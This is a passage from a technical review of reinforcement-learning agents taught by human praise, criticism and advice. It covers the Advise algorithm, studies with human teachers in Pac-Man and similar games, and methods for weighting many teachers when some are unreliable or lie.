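|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1.0, C = 1.0) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
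| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Rare but correct (L = 0.1, C = 1.0) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Frequent but unreliable (L = 1.0, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

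Advise had the highest average in six of the eight comparisons. One exception was Pac-Man with moderate feedback, where action biasing reached 0.25 and Advise 0.13. The other was Frogger with unreliable feedback, where action biasing reached 0.05 and Advise 0.02, both close to no benefit.

When the teacher gave unreliable labels on every move in Pac-Man, Advise neither gained nor lost much (−0.01), because it gives such labels little weight. At $C = 0.8$, ten labels on the best action produce six net votes on average, and each vote multiplies the odds by four. At $C = 0.55$, ten labels produce only one net vote, which multiplies the odds by 1.22. Multiplying the odds by 64 takes about five labels from the better teacher and about 207 from the worse one. Control sharing did so badly with the same labels because it handed whole decisions to the teacher, however unreliable the labels were.

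The table published by Griffith and colleagues has an error in its column headings. It lists "Reduced Consistency" as $L = 0.1$, $C = 1.0$ and "Reduced Frequency" as $L = 1.0$, $C = 0.55$, while the text and the learning curves use these values the other way round. The names seem to be correct and the numbers swapped, because the text describes the column containing −2.87 as an example of reduced consistency. Also, in a separate Pac-Man experiment with $L = 1.0$ and $C = 0.55$, action biasing worked best when the researchers set the value of feedback to zero. This fits action biasing's result of −0.33 in the "Reduced Consistency" column, but not its +0.16 in the "Reduced Frequency" column. In the submitted draft, the second column was apparently the one for infrequent feedback, and a reviewer complained that the table and the graphs used different orders. The researchers may then have rearranged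 the columns without moving the $L$ and $C$ values. A shorter paper by Griffith and colleagues from the same year repeats the error.

The comparison also gave Advise an advantage in most of the settings, because it received the correct value of $C$ each time while the rival methods kept constants tuned for the ideal case. Griffith and colleagues argued that knowing $C$ would not have helped to set those constants. But a developer who knew that only 55% of the labels were correct could have turned action biasing down, or off, and so avoided the −0.33. The ideal case is a fairer test, and Advise clearly won it in both games, though with a teacher who commented correctly on every move of 300 games. One reviewer doubted that the gain justified so much information and suggested demonstrating good play to the agent instead. Griffith and colleagues replied that people sometimes find it easier to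 criticise a move than to give a perfect demonstration.

### A larger board and a wrong estimate of C

Griffith and colleagues then enlarged Frogger to a six-by-six grid with four cars, which had 33,360 states. That was too many to label by hand, so they ran Bayesian Q-learning 500 times for 50,000 games each and treated the highest-valued action in each state as correct. The teacher commented on half the moves and was correct 80% of the time. Advise still learned faster than the agent without a teacher, with its feedback settings unchanged. The rival methods, with their old constants, had almost no effect on this board.

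A developer will rarely know the true $C$, so the researchers also tried wrong values. With a teacher who was correct 80% of the time and commented on half the moves, they told Advise that $C$ was 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55. The estimate of 0.55 wasted most of the feedback, and the agent learned about as slowly as it did alone. The estimate of 1.0 made learning faster than the true value did, though the shorter paper describes the improvement as slight. (At exactly 1.0 the factor $C/(1-C)$ would be infinite, so the program presumably used a value just below it.)

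Too much trust probably did no harm here because labels were plentiful. If half of all moves get a label, the common states soon collect enough labels for the majority to be right, so an agent that always follows the majority seldom goes wrong. With only a few labels, too much trust is dangerous. If the agent estimates that a label has a 0.99 chance of being correct, one net vote multiplies the odds by 99. An agent that is already 95% sure of the best move will then choose the worse move about 84% of the time if the teacher mistakenly praises the only alternative.

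Griffith and colleagues also warn that overestimating $C$ can lead to a poor policy when feedback is rare. In their main paper they still recommend the closest overestimate, but in the shorter paper they recommend an estimate as close to the true value as possible. A reviewer had suggested the main paper's wording. The shorter paper's advice seems safer, because the experiment covered only one true value of $C$ and one feedback likelihood.

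Their claim that Advise copes well with an inaccurate estimate of a teacher's consistency also needs qualifying. All three estimates were above 0.5, as was the true value, so the agent always counted "right" in a move's favour and "wrong" against it. Yamagata and colleagues later fixed the estimate at 0.8 for teachers whose real consistency varied, including some who were usually wrong, and reported "a severe impact" on performance. If an agent assumes a consistency of 0.8 for a hostile teacher, each net vote for a bad move multiplies that move's odds by four.

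### Assumptions about the teacher

Griffith and colleagues built the simulated teacher to meet Advise's assumptions, so their experiments could show how Advise performs when those assumptions hold, but not how often they hold for people. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) raised this point and called for further experiments with human users.

Advise assumes that the teacher knows the best action and that errors arise only in communicating the feedback, for example when the teacher presses the wrong button. But a teacher may also misunderstand the game. If they believe that Pac-Man should always keep away from the ghost, even when the quickest safe route passes close to it, they will give the same wrong label every time that state comes up. Ten such labels at $C = 0.8$ multiply the odds of the wrong move by $4^{10}$, or about a million. The formula counts them as ten separate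 pieces of evidence, although they all come from one mistaken belief. The agent can still correct the error from its own experience, but it will need a great deal of experience.

People may also change how they judge during training. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined real-time feedback from 50 people on three games, including bowling and hide-and-seek. Stretches of play that looked nearly identical often got very different ratings at different moments. Some of this could be random noise, which a low $C$ would allow for. But if people grow stricter as the agent improves, as the COACH method assumes, no single value of $C$ describes them throughout. The value may also differ between states, since a teacher can be reliable when the ghost is far away and poor at judging a narrow escape.

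A reviewer raised a related problem from animal training. To teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. An expert teacher using Advise might likewise praise moves that are not yet the best. Griffith and colleagues replied that the early labels would guide exploration and that the agent would rely on its own values once the teacher stopped. This works if the game awards points for the final behaviour. The problem is also limited, because approaching the chain is the best action for a rat that is far from it. But if a teacher praises an action in a state where a better one is available, that praise stays in the vote count until later labels or the agent's experience outweigh it.

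The same reviewer found the assumption of one best action too strong. This assumption probably does less harm than the others. If two moves are equally good and the teacher praises both, both gain votes over the bad moves, and it hardly matters which one the agent takes. Griffith and colleagues replied that they expected learning to be slower in this case but still to succeed. They had no results to support this, because they had removed such ties from their experiments by taking ten points off the extra good actions.

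Delayed feedback is a more serious problem. Advise applies every label to the action the agent has just taken, and Griffith and colleagues left delayed feedback for future work. The reviewer suggested that Advise might cope with delays better than other methods because it allows for inconsistent labels. That would be true if delays caused random errors, but the errors often follow a pattern. When Pac-Man moves towards the ghost by mistake and immediately turns back, a "wrong" that arrives one move late is applied to the turn back, which was correct. A slow teacher would thus repeatedly discourage the agent from recovering after its mistakes.

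Finally, Advise needs a lot of feedback. Erskine and colleagues list this as one of its main limitations, along with its need to know $C$ in advance and its restriction to a single teacher. The lowest feedback likelihood in the 2013 experiments was 10%, and one reviewer had wanted to see results below 1%. Hearts appeared on only about 0.1% of Meta AI's responses. Advise stores votes separately for each state and cannot apply them to similar ones, so at a rate of 0.1%, the agent would have to act in the same state about a thousand times to receive one label there.

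## Did policy shaping work when the teachers were people?

Policy shaping worked with human teachers, at least in a small version of Pac-Man, where people taught better than a program did. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 volunteers from a university campus to judge recorded games. The volunteers first played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised on one video. They then watched two five-minute videos, each showing a series of games on a different board. After each move, Pac-Man paused briefly so that the volunteer could press "c" for a correct action or "b" for a bad one. They pressed neither about 30% of the time. The experimenters had played and recorded the games beforehand, so all volunteers judged the same moves.

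The researchers then trained agents on each volunteer's labels separately, with 30 runs of 1,000 games per volunteer. The agent used ordinary Q-learning and multiplied its own action probabilities by those from the labels, with $C$ set to 0.7. They used the formula that treats each action on its own, so several moves in one state could count as good. Since Q-learning eventually masters both boards without help, they compared average scores over the 1,000 games, which are higher when the agent learns faster.

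A simulated teacher labelled the same videos. The teacher was a program that had learned one policy that always wins. It approved moves that matched this policy, rejected moves that didn't, and skipped any it had never encountered.

| Teacher | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |
| Volunteers told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
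| Volunteers told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The simulated teacher raised the average score by 18 points on each board. The volunteers, following their original instructions, raised it by 36 points on one board and 59 on the other. The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do better than the volunteers. They examined its labels and found that it had rejected moves that would have won the game in a different way, whereas people could approve of several good strategies. A simulated teacher that accepted every winning move might well have beaten the volunteers.

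The published margins of error also understate the uncertainty in the volunteers' scores. The margin on the first board is about one point, but that calculation counts 780 training runs as independent samples when only 26 people supplied the labels.

### What silence means

Advise ignores silence, which may waste information if people leave three moves in ten unlabelled. Cederborg and colleagues therefore ran a second round. They told 13 volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had not made a mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same two videos again, mirrored to look new.

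The volunteers who thought silence meant disapproval gave labels about as useful as before. Those who thought silence meant approval did worse, and their agents scored about the same as the simulated teacher's. Their instructions allowed them to stay silent when Pac-Man played reasonably well, so they probably pressed "c" less often.

The researchers also varied how the agent interpreted silence. With the labels from the first round, it learned faster when it counted silence as "right", even for volunteers who thought silence meant disapproval. In another test, the researchers labelled every move in the videos "right", then labelled every move "wrong", and the agent did significantly better with the "right" labels. The experimenters playing in the videos sometimes won, while a random player almost always dies in this game, so their moves were better than random ones. This suggests that counting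 silence as approval helped partly because it taught the agent to copy the experimenters.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that the meaning of silence depends on the teacher's habits. In their online studies, people taught a cartoon dog to chase away rats that came from 12 points around the screen. They could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In 125 of 227 sessions with volunteers, the teacher usually rewarded correct moves but did nothing after most mistakes. In 93 sessions the teacher usually responded to both, in 6 mainly punished mistakes, and in 3 rarely responded at all. Silence suggests a mistake when the teacher usually rewards correct moves and a correct move when the teacher mainly punishes mistakes.

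Their model describes a teacher with three numbers. The teacher misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$, stays silent after an action that seems correct with probability $\mu^+$, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability $\mu^-$. The probability of silence is then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

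Suppose a teacher who mainly rewards has $\mu^+ = 0.1$ and $\mu^- = 0.9$, and misjudges one action in five. This teacher stays silent after 26% of correct actions and 74% of wrong ones, so each silence divides the odds that the action was correct by about 2.8. A "right" label from the same teacher multiplies those odds by four. If the teacher mainly punishes and we swap the two $\mu$ values, silence multiplies the odds by about 2.8 instead. If the two values are equal, silence carries no information.

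Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this model. For SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), a developer has to specify the teacher's habits in advance, and the algorithm can perform very badly if the developer gets them wrong. I-SABL infers the habits during training. Once explicit labels have identified the correct move in some situations, the agent can compare how often the teacher stayed silent there after correct and incorrect moves. In the user studies, these algorithms needed less feedback than algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward.

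The mix of habits differed greatly between groups. When Loftin and colleagues repeated the task with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, in 446 of 519 sessions the teacher usually responded to both correct and incorrect moves. The earlier volunteers had come partly from online dog-training communities, one of them devoted to positive reinforcement, which may explain why so many preferred to reward. The share of teachers who usually responded to both kinds of move was between 83% and 88% whether they were teaching a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, although the researchers had expected people to be more reluctant to punish the dog.

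A developer who wants to learn from silence in pooled feedback therefore needs to know something about the people who were silent. Meta's reward model counted every response without a heart as a 0, regardless of who had withheld it.

### Praise that depends on what the agent does now

The volunteers in the Pac-Man study watched recordings, so they could not react to an agent's progress. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether progress changes how people judge an agent. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

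The dog followed a script. For its first two walks, some workers saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, some an "alright" dog that took a detour, and some a "good" dog that took the best route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. Whether workers praised or punished the first step of the detour depended on what the dog had done before. Those who had seen the bad dog gave that step an average of +9.8, those who had seen the alright dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8.

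MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback roughly follows the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s), \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a'} \pi(s,a')\,Q^{\pi}(s,a')$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected long-run reward if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average of these values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Suppose that in some Pac-Man state $Q^{\pi}$ is 503 for stepping right, 491 for stepping left, and −500 for stepping up into the ghost. The advantages then depend on how often the agent takes each of these steps.

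| What the agent usually does | Right | Left | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes up | +1,003 | +991 | 0 |
| Goes right or left equally often | +6 | −6 | −997 |
| Goes right | 0 | −12 | −1,003 |

A teacher who followed this table would praise the step left while the agent kept running into the ghost, and criticise it once the agent had learned a better action. The teacher would also gradually stop praising the step right as the agent adopted it. This is another possible explanation for why people gave Cobot less feedback over time.

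The dog experiment supports the claim that feedback depends on current behaviour more strongly than it supports this exact formula. For a dog that already took the detour, the first step of another detour has an advantage of zero. Yet workers who had watched such a dog punished that step at least as harshly as workers who had seen a good dog get worse. They may have been comparing the dog partly with its past behaviour and partly with the best route.

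In COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), each piece of feedback $f$ changes the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s,a)$ is the direction in which changing those numbers most increases the probability of the action just taken. Positive feedback moves the numbers in that direction, negative feedback moves them the opposite way, and without feedback they stay the same. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ corrects for the agent taking some actions, and so getting feedback on them, more often than others. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

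### The trouble with old votes

If people judge this way, adding up all their labels, as Advise does, can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent keeps running into the ghost, and the teacher praises it five times for going left instead. When the agent later discovers that it can go right, the teacher praises that twice, stops once it has become a habit, and marks two later steps to the left as "wrong". Going left now has a net score of three and going right has two. With $C = 0.8$, Advise favours going left by four to one, although the teacher wants the agent to go right.

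The five early labels were errors by Advise's definition, because going left was never the best action. But the teacher made no mistake and wasn't lying. Giving older labels less weight would help with the step left but could make the agent forget the step right, because the teacher stopped praising it once the agent had learned it.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds based on its camera images. A trainer with a game controller taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so the program applied feedback to the action the robot had taken about 0.2 seconds earlier.

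TAMER, which predicts the teacher's approval, learned three of the five behaviours on the same robot but tended to forget them. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near the ball and later a single reward for the same thing. The single reward lowered TAMER's estimate of the trainer's approval, and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any reward strengthens the behaviour.

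The robot's trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved. COACH was designed for feedback that follows this pattern, so the trial shows that COACH can work with a skilled teacher, but not how well it would work with an ordinary one. The researchers didn't test Advise on the robot.

### Saying "right" instead of "good"

A teacher who can only judge moves has to wait for the agent to make a good one. When there are four moves, a "wrong" is much less informative than a "right". At $C = 0.8$, if the only label so far is one "wrong", each of the other three moves has a probability of 31%. An instruction such as "go right" names the move at once. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* reserves the term "policy shaping" for such instructions, and classes methods that use right-or-wrong labels as guided exploration.

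*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2018) compared teaching by praise and criticism with teaching by instruction, using 24 people who were not experts in machine learning. Each person trained two agents to find an injured person in a Minecraft-like game and bring him to the exit while avoiding radiation. For the policy-shaping agent, they commented aloud in their own words, and software sorted the comments into positive and negative. For the other agent, they said "up", "down", "left" or "right". That agent obeyed immediately, kept going in that direction for several steps, and followed the instruction again whenever it returned to the same state, unless the teacher had replaced that instruction.

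The participants found the advised agent less frustrating, clearer and more intelligent than the policy-shaping agent. It also took less time to train and earned more reward, although people gave both agents about the same amount of input. But the kind of feedback wasn't the only difference between the agents. The advised agent applied each instruction to several steps, and its software had to recognise only four words. The policy-shaping agent depended on a program trained on film reviews to classify remarks such as "You're wasting time" as praise or criticism. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from replacing judgements with advice.

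Krening and Feigh designed their agent to always follow a person's advice because they had found that following it only some of the time made people more frustrated and uncertain. But weighing feedback against experience protects Advise from unreliable teachers. An agent that always follows advice will repeat a false instruction every time it returns to the state where the instruction was given, until somebody corrects it.

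### Sentences in place of votes

In Advise, a vote applies only to the exact state in which the teacher gave it. Language can help an agent to generalise. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, trained a neural network on sentences that each described a move in Frogger and the surroundings at the time. In a new state, the program picks the training sentence that fits best and uses the network to turn it into a probability for each move. The agent then multiplies its own probabilities by these, in place of the feedback policy's.

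On three Frogger maps not used in its training, this agent learned faster than both ordinary Q-learning and a version of policy shaping that had the same example moves but no sentences. But other agents, not people, supplied the moves, and a grammar based on things people had said generated the sentences. To imitate human error, the researchers used a random grammar rule for 20% or 40% of the sentences. The agent trained on more errors did better on two of the maps, perhaps because the errors kept the network from fitting its training examples too closely.

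*Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2021) used 1,935 examples with explanations written by Mechanical Turk users. One network generates advice from an image of the game, and another turns the advice into a score for each move. The agent takes a weighted average of these scores and the scores from its own experience. The agent with advice learned a reasonable policy quickly, while an agent without advice struggled for the first 3,000 games. When the only rewards were for reaching the goal or dying, the agent without advice learned to stay where it was.

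Both language methods bring back a problem that Advise was meant to solve, because someone has to decide in advance how long the agent should rely on its teachers. Harrison and colleagues tried several schedules for reducing the influence of the sentences over time and reported the best results. Tasrin and colleagues reduced the weight of the advice in fixed steps until it reached zero after about 6,000 games.

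### Small games with one teacher each

The human studies show that untrained people can give labels good enough to speed up learning in a small game. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, such games are popular because experiments run quickly and participants need no special knowledge. The games also make the agent's task easy. In Loftin and colleagues' study, the dog faced only 12 situations, and its choice never affected which situation came next. Cederborg and colleagues' agents would have mastered both boards without a teacher.

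The studies also provide little evidence about pooling. Tasrin and colleagues combined explanations from many people, but they didn't compare the result with learning from one person. In the experiments where people taught by praise and criticism, each agent learned from a single teacher, so these experiments didn't test what happens when teachers disagree.

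## How can an agent learn from many teachers when some are wrong or hostile?

Advise can learn from several teachers at once if each has their own consistency. Yamagata and colleagues write $C_n$ for the consistency of teacher $n$ and $\Delta_n(a)$ for that teacher's net votes for action $a$, and multiply the teachers' policies together. In the simpler form of the Advise formula, this gives

$$\pi_F(a) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \left(\frac{C_n}{1-C_n}\right)^{\Delta_n(a)}$$

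The agent can therefore use every label without counting all teachers equally.

Suppose Pac-Man has two possible moves, A and B, and A is better. Honest teachers with a consistency of 0.8 give A a total of three net votes, and a liar gives B five. Which move the agent favors depends on the consistency it assigns to the liar.

| Consistency assigned to the liar | Weight of A | Weight of B | Resulting odds |
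|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4³ = 64 | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 16 to 1 for B |
| 0.5 | 64 | 1 | 64 to 1 for A |
| 0.2 | 64 | 4⁻⁵ = 1/1,024 | 65,536 to 1 for A |

At 0.5, the agent ignores the liar. At 0.2, it counts the liar's votes in reverse, so the five lies make it even surer of A. This works because a label has only two possible values. (A liar who had to name the best of four moves would give less away, since the agent could cross out the named move and still have three left.)

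The same five labels can therefore ruin the decision or improve it, and the difference lies entirely in the agent's estimate of $C_n$.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

If the developer knew the best action in every state, they could estimate a teacher's consistency by counting how often the teacher's feedback was correct. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses a similar problem in medical statistics: estimating how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current estimates of the observers' reliability to calculate how likely each possible answer is. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the observers' reliability. The steps repeat until the estimates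 stop changing.

*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) explains that Dawid and Skene's model gives each person a confusion matrix, a table of how likely they are to report each possible answer for each true answer. The matrix can describe an observer who often misses an illness but never reports one that isn't there. Advise has only one number per teacher, so it can't distinguish a teacher who praises too freely from one who criticises too freely.

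Yamagata and colleagues apply EM to one teacher and one pair of state and action at a time. Let $h^+$ be the number of times the teacher called the action "right" and $h^-$ the number of times they called it "wrong". The first step calculates $P_1$, the probability that the action is the best one, from these labels and from the agent's own policy. $P_0 = 1 - P_1$ is the probability that it is not. The second step estimates the share of labels that were correct:

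$$C_{\text{new}} = \frac{P_1 h^+ + P_0 h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

Suppose a teacher has called move A "right" once and "wrong" four times, and has said nothing about B. From its own play, the agent gives A a 0.7 probability of being the best move. The procedure starts by assuming a consistency of 0.5, at which labels carry no information, so $P_1$ is 0.7. If A is the best move, one label was correct, and if it isn't, four were. The expected number of correct labels is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 out of five, so the new estimate of the teacher's consistency is 0.38.

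In the second round, the agent treats the teacher as slightly unreliable, so the four "wrong" labels now count in A's favour. $P_1$ rises to 0.91 and the estimate falls to 0.25. But if the agent's own play had given A a probability of 0.3, the agent would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same five labels.

| Estimated consistency after | If the agent's own policy gives A 0.7 | If it gives A 0.3 |
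|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Round 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Round 3 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Many rounds | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The agent uses its own experience to judge whether this teacher seems to be a liar or an honest critic. If the probability were exactly 0.5, the estimate would never change from its initial value.

An estimate from a single pair can be badly wrong, especially early on. If Pac-Man has four untried moves, each starts with a 0.25 probability of being right, so a teacher's first "right" looks like a probable mistake. Yamagata and colleagues therefore keep a running average for each teacher over the pairs the agent meets. A pair counts for more if it has many labels and if the action values in that state are far from zero. All values start at zero, so estimates made before the agent has learned anything have almost no influence. The size of the action values is only a rough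 sign of experience, and the researchers say this measure needs improvement.

The researchers also multiply the weight of past updates by 0.98 at each new update, so the running average reflects roughly the last 50 updates if all of them start with equal weight. The estimate can then adjust when a teacher becomes careless or improves.

They tested the method with eight simulated teachers in the five-by-five Pac-Man game. The teachers' true consistencies were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, and each teacher commented on about a fifth of the moves. Their average consistency was only 0.55, so counting everyone's labels equally would waste most of the information. Over 200 training runs of 2,000 games each, the estimates for all eight teachers approached the true values. The agent learned faster than both an agent without teachers and one that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every teacher. In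 tests with one teacher at a time, a teacher who was correct 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was correct 80% of the time.

These simulated teachers did not lie strategically, however. The worst one gave a false label with a probability of 80%, regardless of the state or the stakes. An agent can easily recognise such a teacher and then learn from its labels by treating them as probably false.

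### Why votes alone cannot expose a liar

Suppose two honest teachers, each correct 80% of the time, label the same moves independently. They agree when both are correct or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Two liars who are each correct 20% of the time also agree in 68% of cases, while an honest teacher and a liar agree in only 32%. An agent that sees only the labels can sort the teachers into two groups but can't tell which group is honest.

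Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, make the same point about people who rate the quality of items. If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, an attacker can create dishonest raters who behave exactly like the reliable ones but shuffle which items they call good. No analysis of the ratings can then separate the groups, so the project manager has to rate some items personally.

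In Pac-Man, the game's points serve the same purpose as those personal ratings. When the agent loses 500 points to the ghost, it gets evidence about its move that teachers can't falsify, and this evidence enters the estimate through the agent's own policy. However, the agent can judge its teachers only where it has already learned something, which is where it needs them least. A liar who wins the agent's trust early could also steer it away from the good move, so that it rarely collects the experience that would expose the lie.

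If there are no points, the developer can use a method that Steinhardt and colleagues propose. Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they should form one large group with similar ratings. If at least a fifth of all raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups that large. The developer rates a few randomly chosen items and keeps the group that agrees best with those ratings. The number of items the developer has to rate doesn't grow with the number of raters. Neither does the number each rater has to judge, as long as there are about as many items as raters. However, in the researchers' formula, halving the share of reliable raters multiplies the number of items each rater has to judge by eight.

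The easier alternative is to assume that most teachers are honest. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) does this for an agent that gets its reward entirely from several trainers, who judge each action as good or bad. The system gives every trainer a trust value between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5, and combines their answers into one verdict. At first it adds up the trust values on each side. As it gathers evidence about the trainers, it shifts towards multiplying probabilities, as Advise does. It raises its trust in trainers who agree with the verdict and lowers it in those who disagree, by an amount that depends on how clear the verdict was.

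If five new trainers answer a first question and three say "good" while two say "bad", the verdict is "good" by 0.6 to 0.4. The system's trust in the three rises to about 0.55, and its trust in the other two falls to about 0.45. This change favours the better trainers if the three were right, but if they were lying, it gives the liars' answers more weight next time.

Guo and colleagues therefore assume that more than half of the trainers do better than chance. In their simulations, 50 trainers each answered about a tenth of 1,000 questions. The combined method was nearly always more accurate than a majority vote, and its advantage grew as the trainers differed more in reliability. When all the trainers were equally accurate, at a level below 75%, voting did slightly better because there were no real differences to learn.

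The system also stores its verdicts, but if the trust on the two sides is nearly balanced, it will probably repeat the question the next time the agent meets the same situation. In a test with five trainers on a ten-by-ten grid with cliffs, an agent trained this way came closer to the best route than one that never repeated a question. It also did better than an agent that asked after every move, which needed about ten times as many answers.

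A majority can also help to sort comparisons. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) shows each pair of short clips of a simulated robot to the whole crowd. It measures how strongly any two people's votes go together, then calculates the set of weights, one per person, that best explains the pattern. These weights are the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the votes. Someone who often agrees with other reliable people gets a large weight, and someone who answers at random gets a weight near zero. The clip with the larger weighted total of votes wins.

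The researchers simulated 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 people, most of whom made mistakes in 15% to 40% of their choices. The weighted vote made fewer errors than a simple majority in about 90% of the crowds. The improvement was usually less than four percentage points, but the agent repeatedly learned its reward from these labels. In a crowd where the weights made a clear difference, the robots trained with the weighted vote also performed better on all three tasks.

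In another experiment with such weights, 11 of 15 simulated people wanted a one-legged robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights separated the two groups at about zero, with the four on the negative side. The four had answered truthfully, but their negative weights reversed their votes, just as Advise reverses a liar's. Chhan and colleagues suggest using the split to learn a separate reward for each group. A developer who does so must first decide whether the smaller group has different preferences or is attacking the system, and the weights look the same in both cases. Later in training, when the robot could run and jump at once, the two groups made the same choices and the split disappeared.

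Crowd-PrefRL needs everybody to label every pair, which ordinary users of a chatbot would never do. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, remove this requirement by learning the reward and the trust in each person together. In their model, the probability that person $k$ prefers clip $i$ to clip $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R(i) - R(j))\big)$$

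where $R$ is the reward of a clip and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The trust value $\alpha_k$ is positive for a reliable person, near zero for a random one and negative for a liar. The shared reward links people who have never judged the same clips.

We can't tell from the feedback alone which of the two camps is honest, because reversing the sign of the reward and of all the trust values leaves every probability unchanged. But a robot trained on the reversed reward would do the opposite of what honest people want. Hosseini and colleagues start training with a reward of zero and equal influence for everyone, so the larger camp determines the sign of the learned reward. When reliable people outnumbered liars in their simulations, the method learned the correct sign in about 99% of the settings.

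Performance may suffer well before saboteurs reach a majority. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) reports a simulation with 40 normal workers, 5 experts and up to 40 saboteurs. Two probabilistic methods stayed accurate until saboteurs made up about 35% of the workers, though their results varied increasingly between runs. Once the share reached about 30%, a majority vote weighted by estimated reliability did worse than an unweighted vote, which suggests that using unreliable trust estimates can be worse than using none.

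### Asking about uncertain actions

Erskine and colleagues made two changes to multi-teacher Advise. First, they replaced EM with variational inference, which estimates a probability distribution for each teacher's consistency rather than a single number. The method pools a teacher's labels from all states, so it can distinguish a teacher with two correct labels from one with two hundred. It also lets the developer build in an initial opinion about the teachers.

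The researchers set every teacher's initial consistency estimate at 0.9, as if the teacher had already given 100 labels, 90 of them correct. This protects an honest teacher from a few unlucky labels at the start. It also settles the question of the two camps, because the agent starts by presuming that everyone is honest. But suppose a teacher is correct only 30% of the time and the agent can recognise every mistake. After $n$ labels, the estimate is about $(90 + 0.3n)/(100 + n)$, which falls to 0.5 only after 200 labels. Until then, the agent counts the teacher's lies as evidence for the wrong action, though with less weight as the estimate falls.

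In Pac-Man, agents that estimated the teacher's consistency did well whether the teacher was correct 80% or only 20% of the time. The best result came from an agent that assumed a consistency of 0.8 and had a teacher who was correct 80% of the time. Estimating consistency therefore lowers performance, a loss that a developer with trustworthy teachers can avoid by assuming a fixed value.

The second change was to let the agent choose its questions. After each game, it looks back at the actions it took and asks the teachers about those whose quality is most uncertain. If there are $N$ possible actions and the agent gives an action a probability $p$ of being the best, the uncertainty is

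$$\mathcal{H} = -p'\log_2 p' - (1-p')\log_2(1-p'), \qquad p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/(N-1)}$$

The conversion from $p$ to $p'$ makes uncertainty highest when $p = 1/N$, where the agent knows nothing about the action. With four actions, uncertainty is at its maximum of 1 when $p = 0.25$ and falls to about 0.72 when $p = 0.57$.

The researchers compared an agent without teachers, one that asked about random actions and one that asked about uncertain actions. Four simulated teachers with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 answered questions about the grid games. In Taxi, the agent carries passengers across a map, and in Frozen Lake it has to cross ice without falling into a hole. Game scores measure the area under the learning curve, so a higher score means faster learning.

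| Task | No teachers | Random questions | Uncertain actions |
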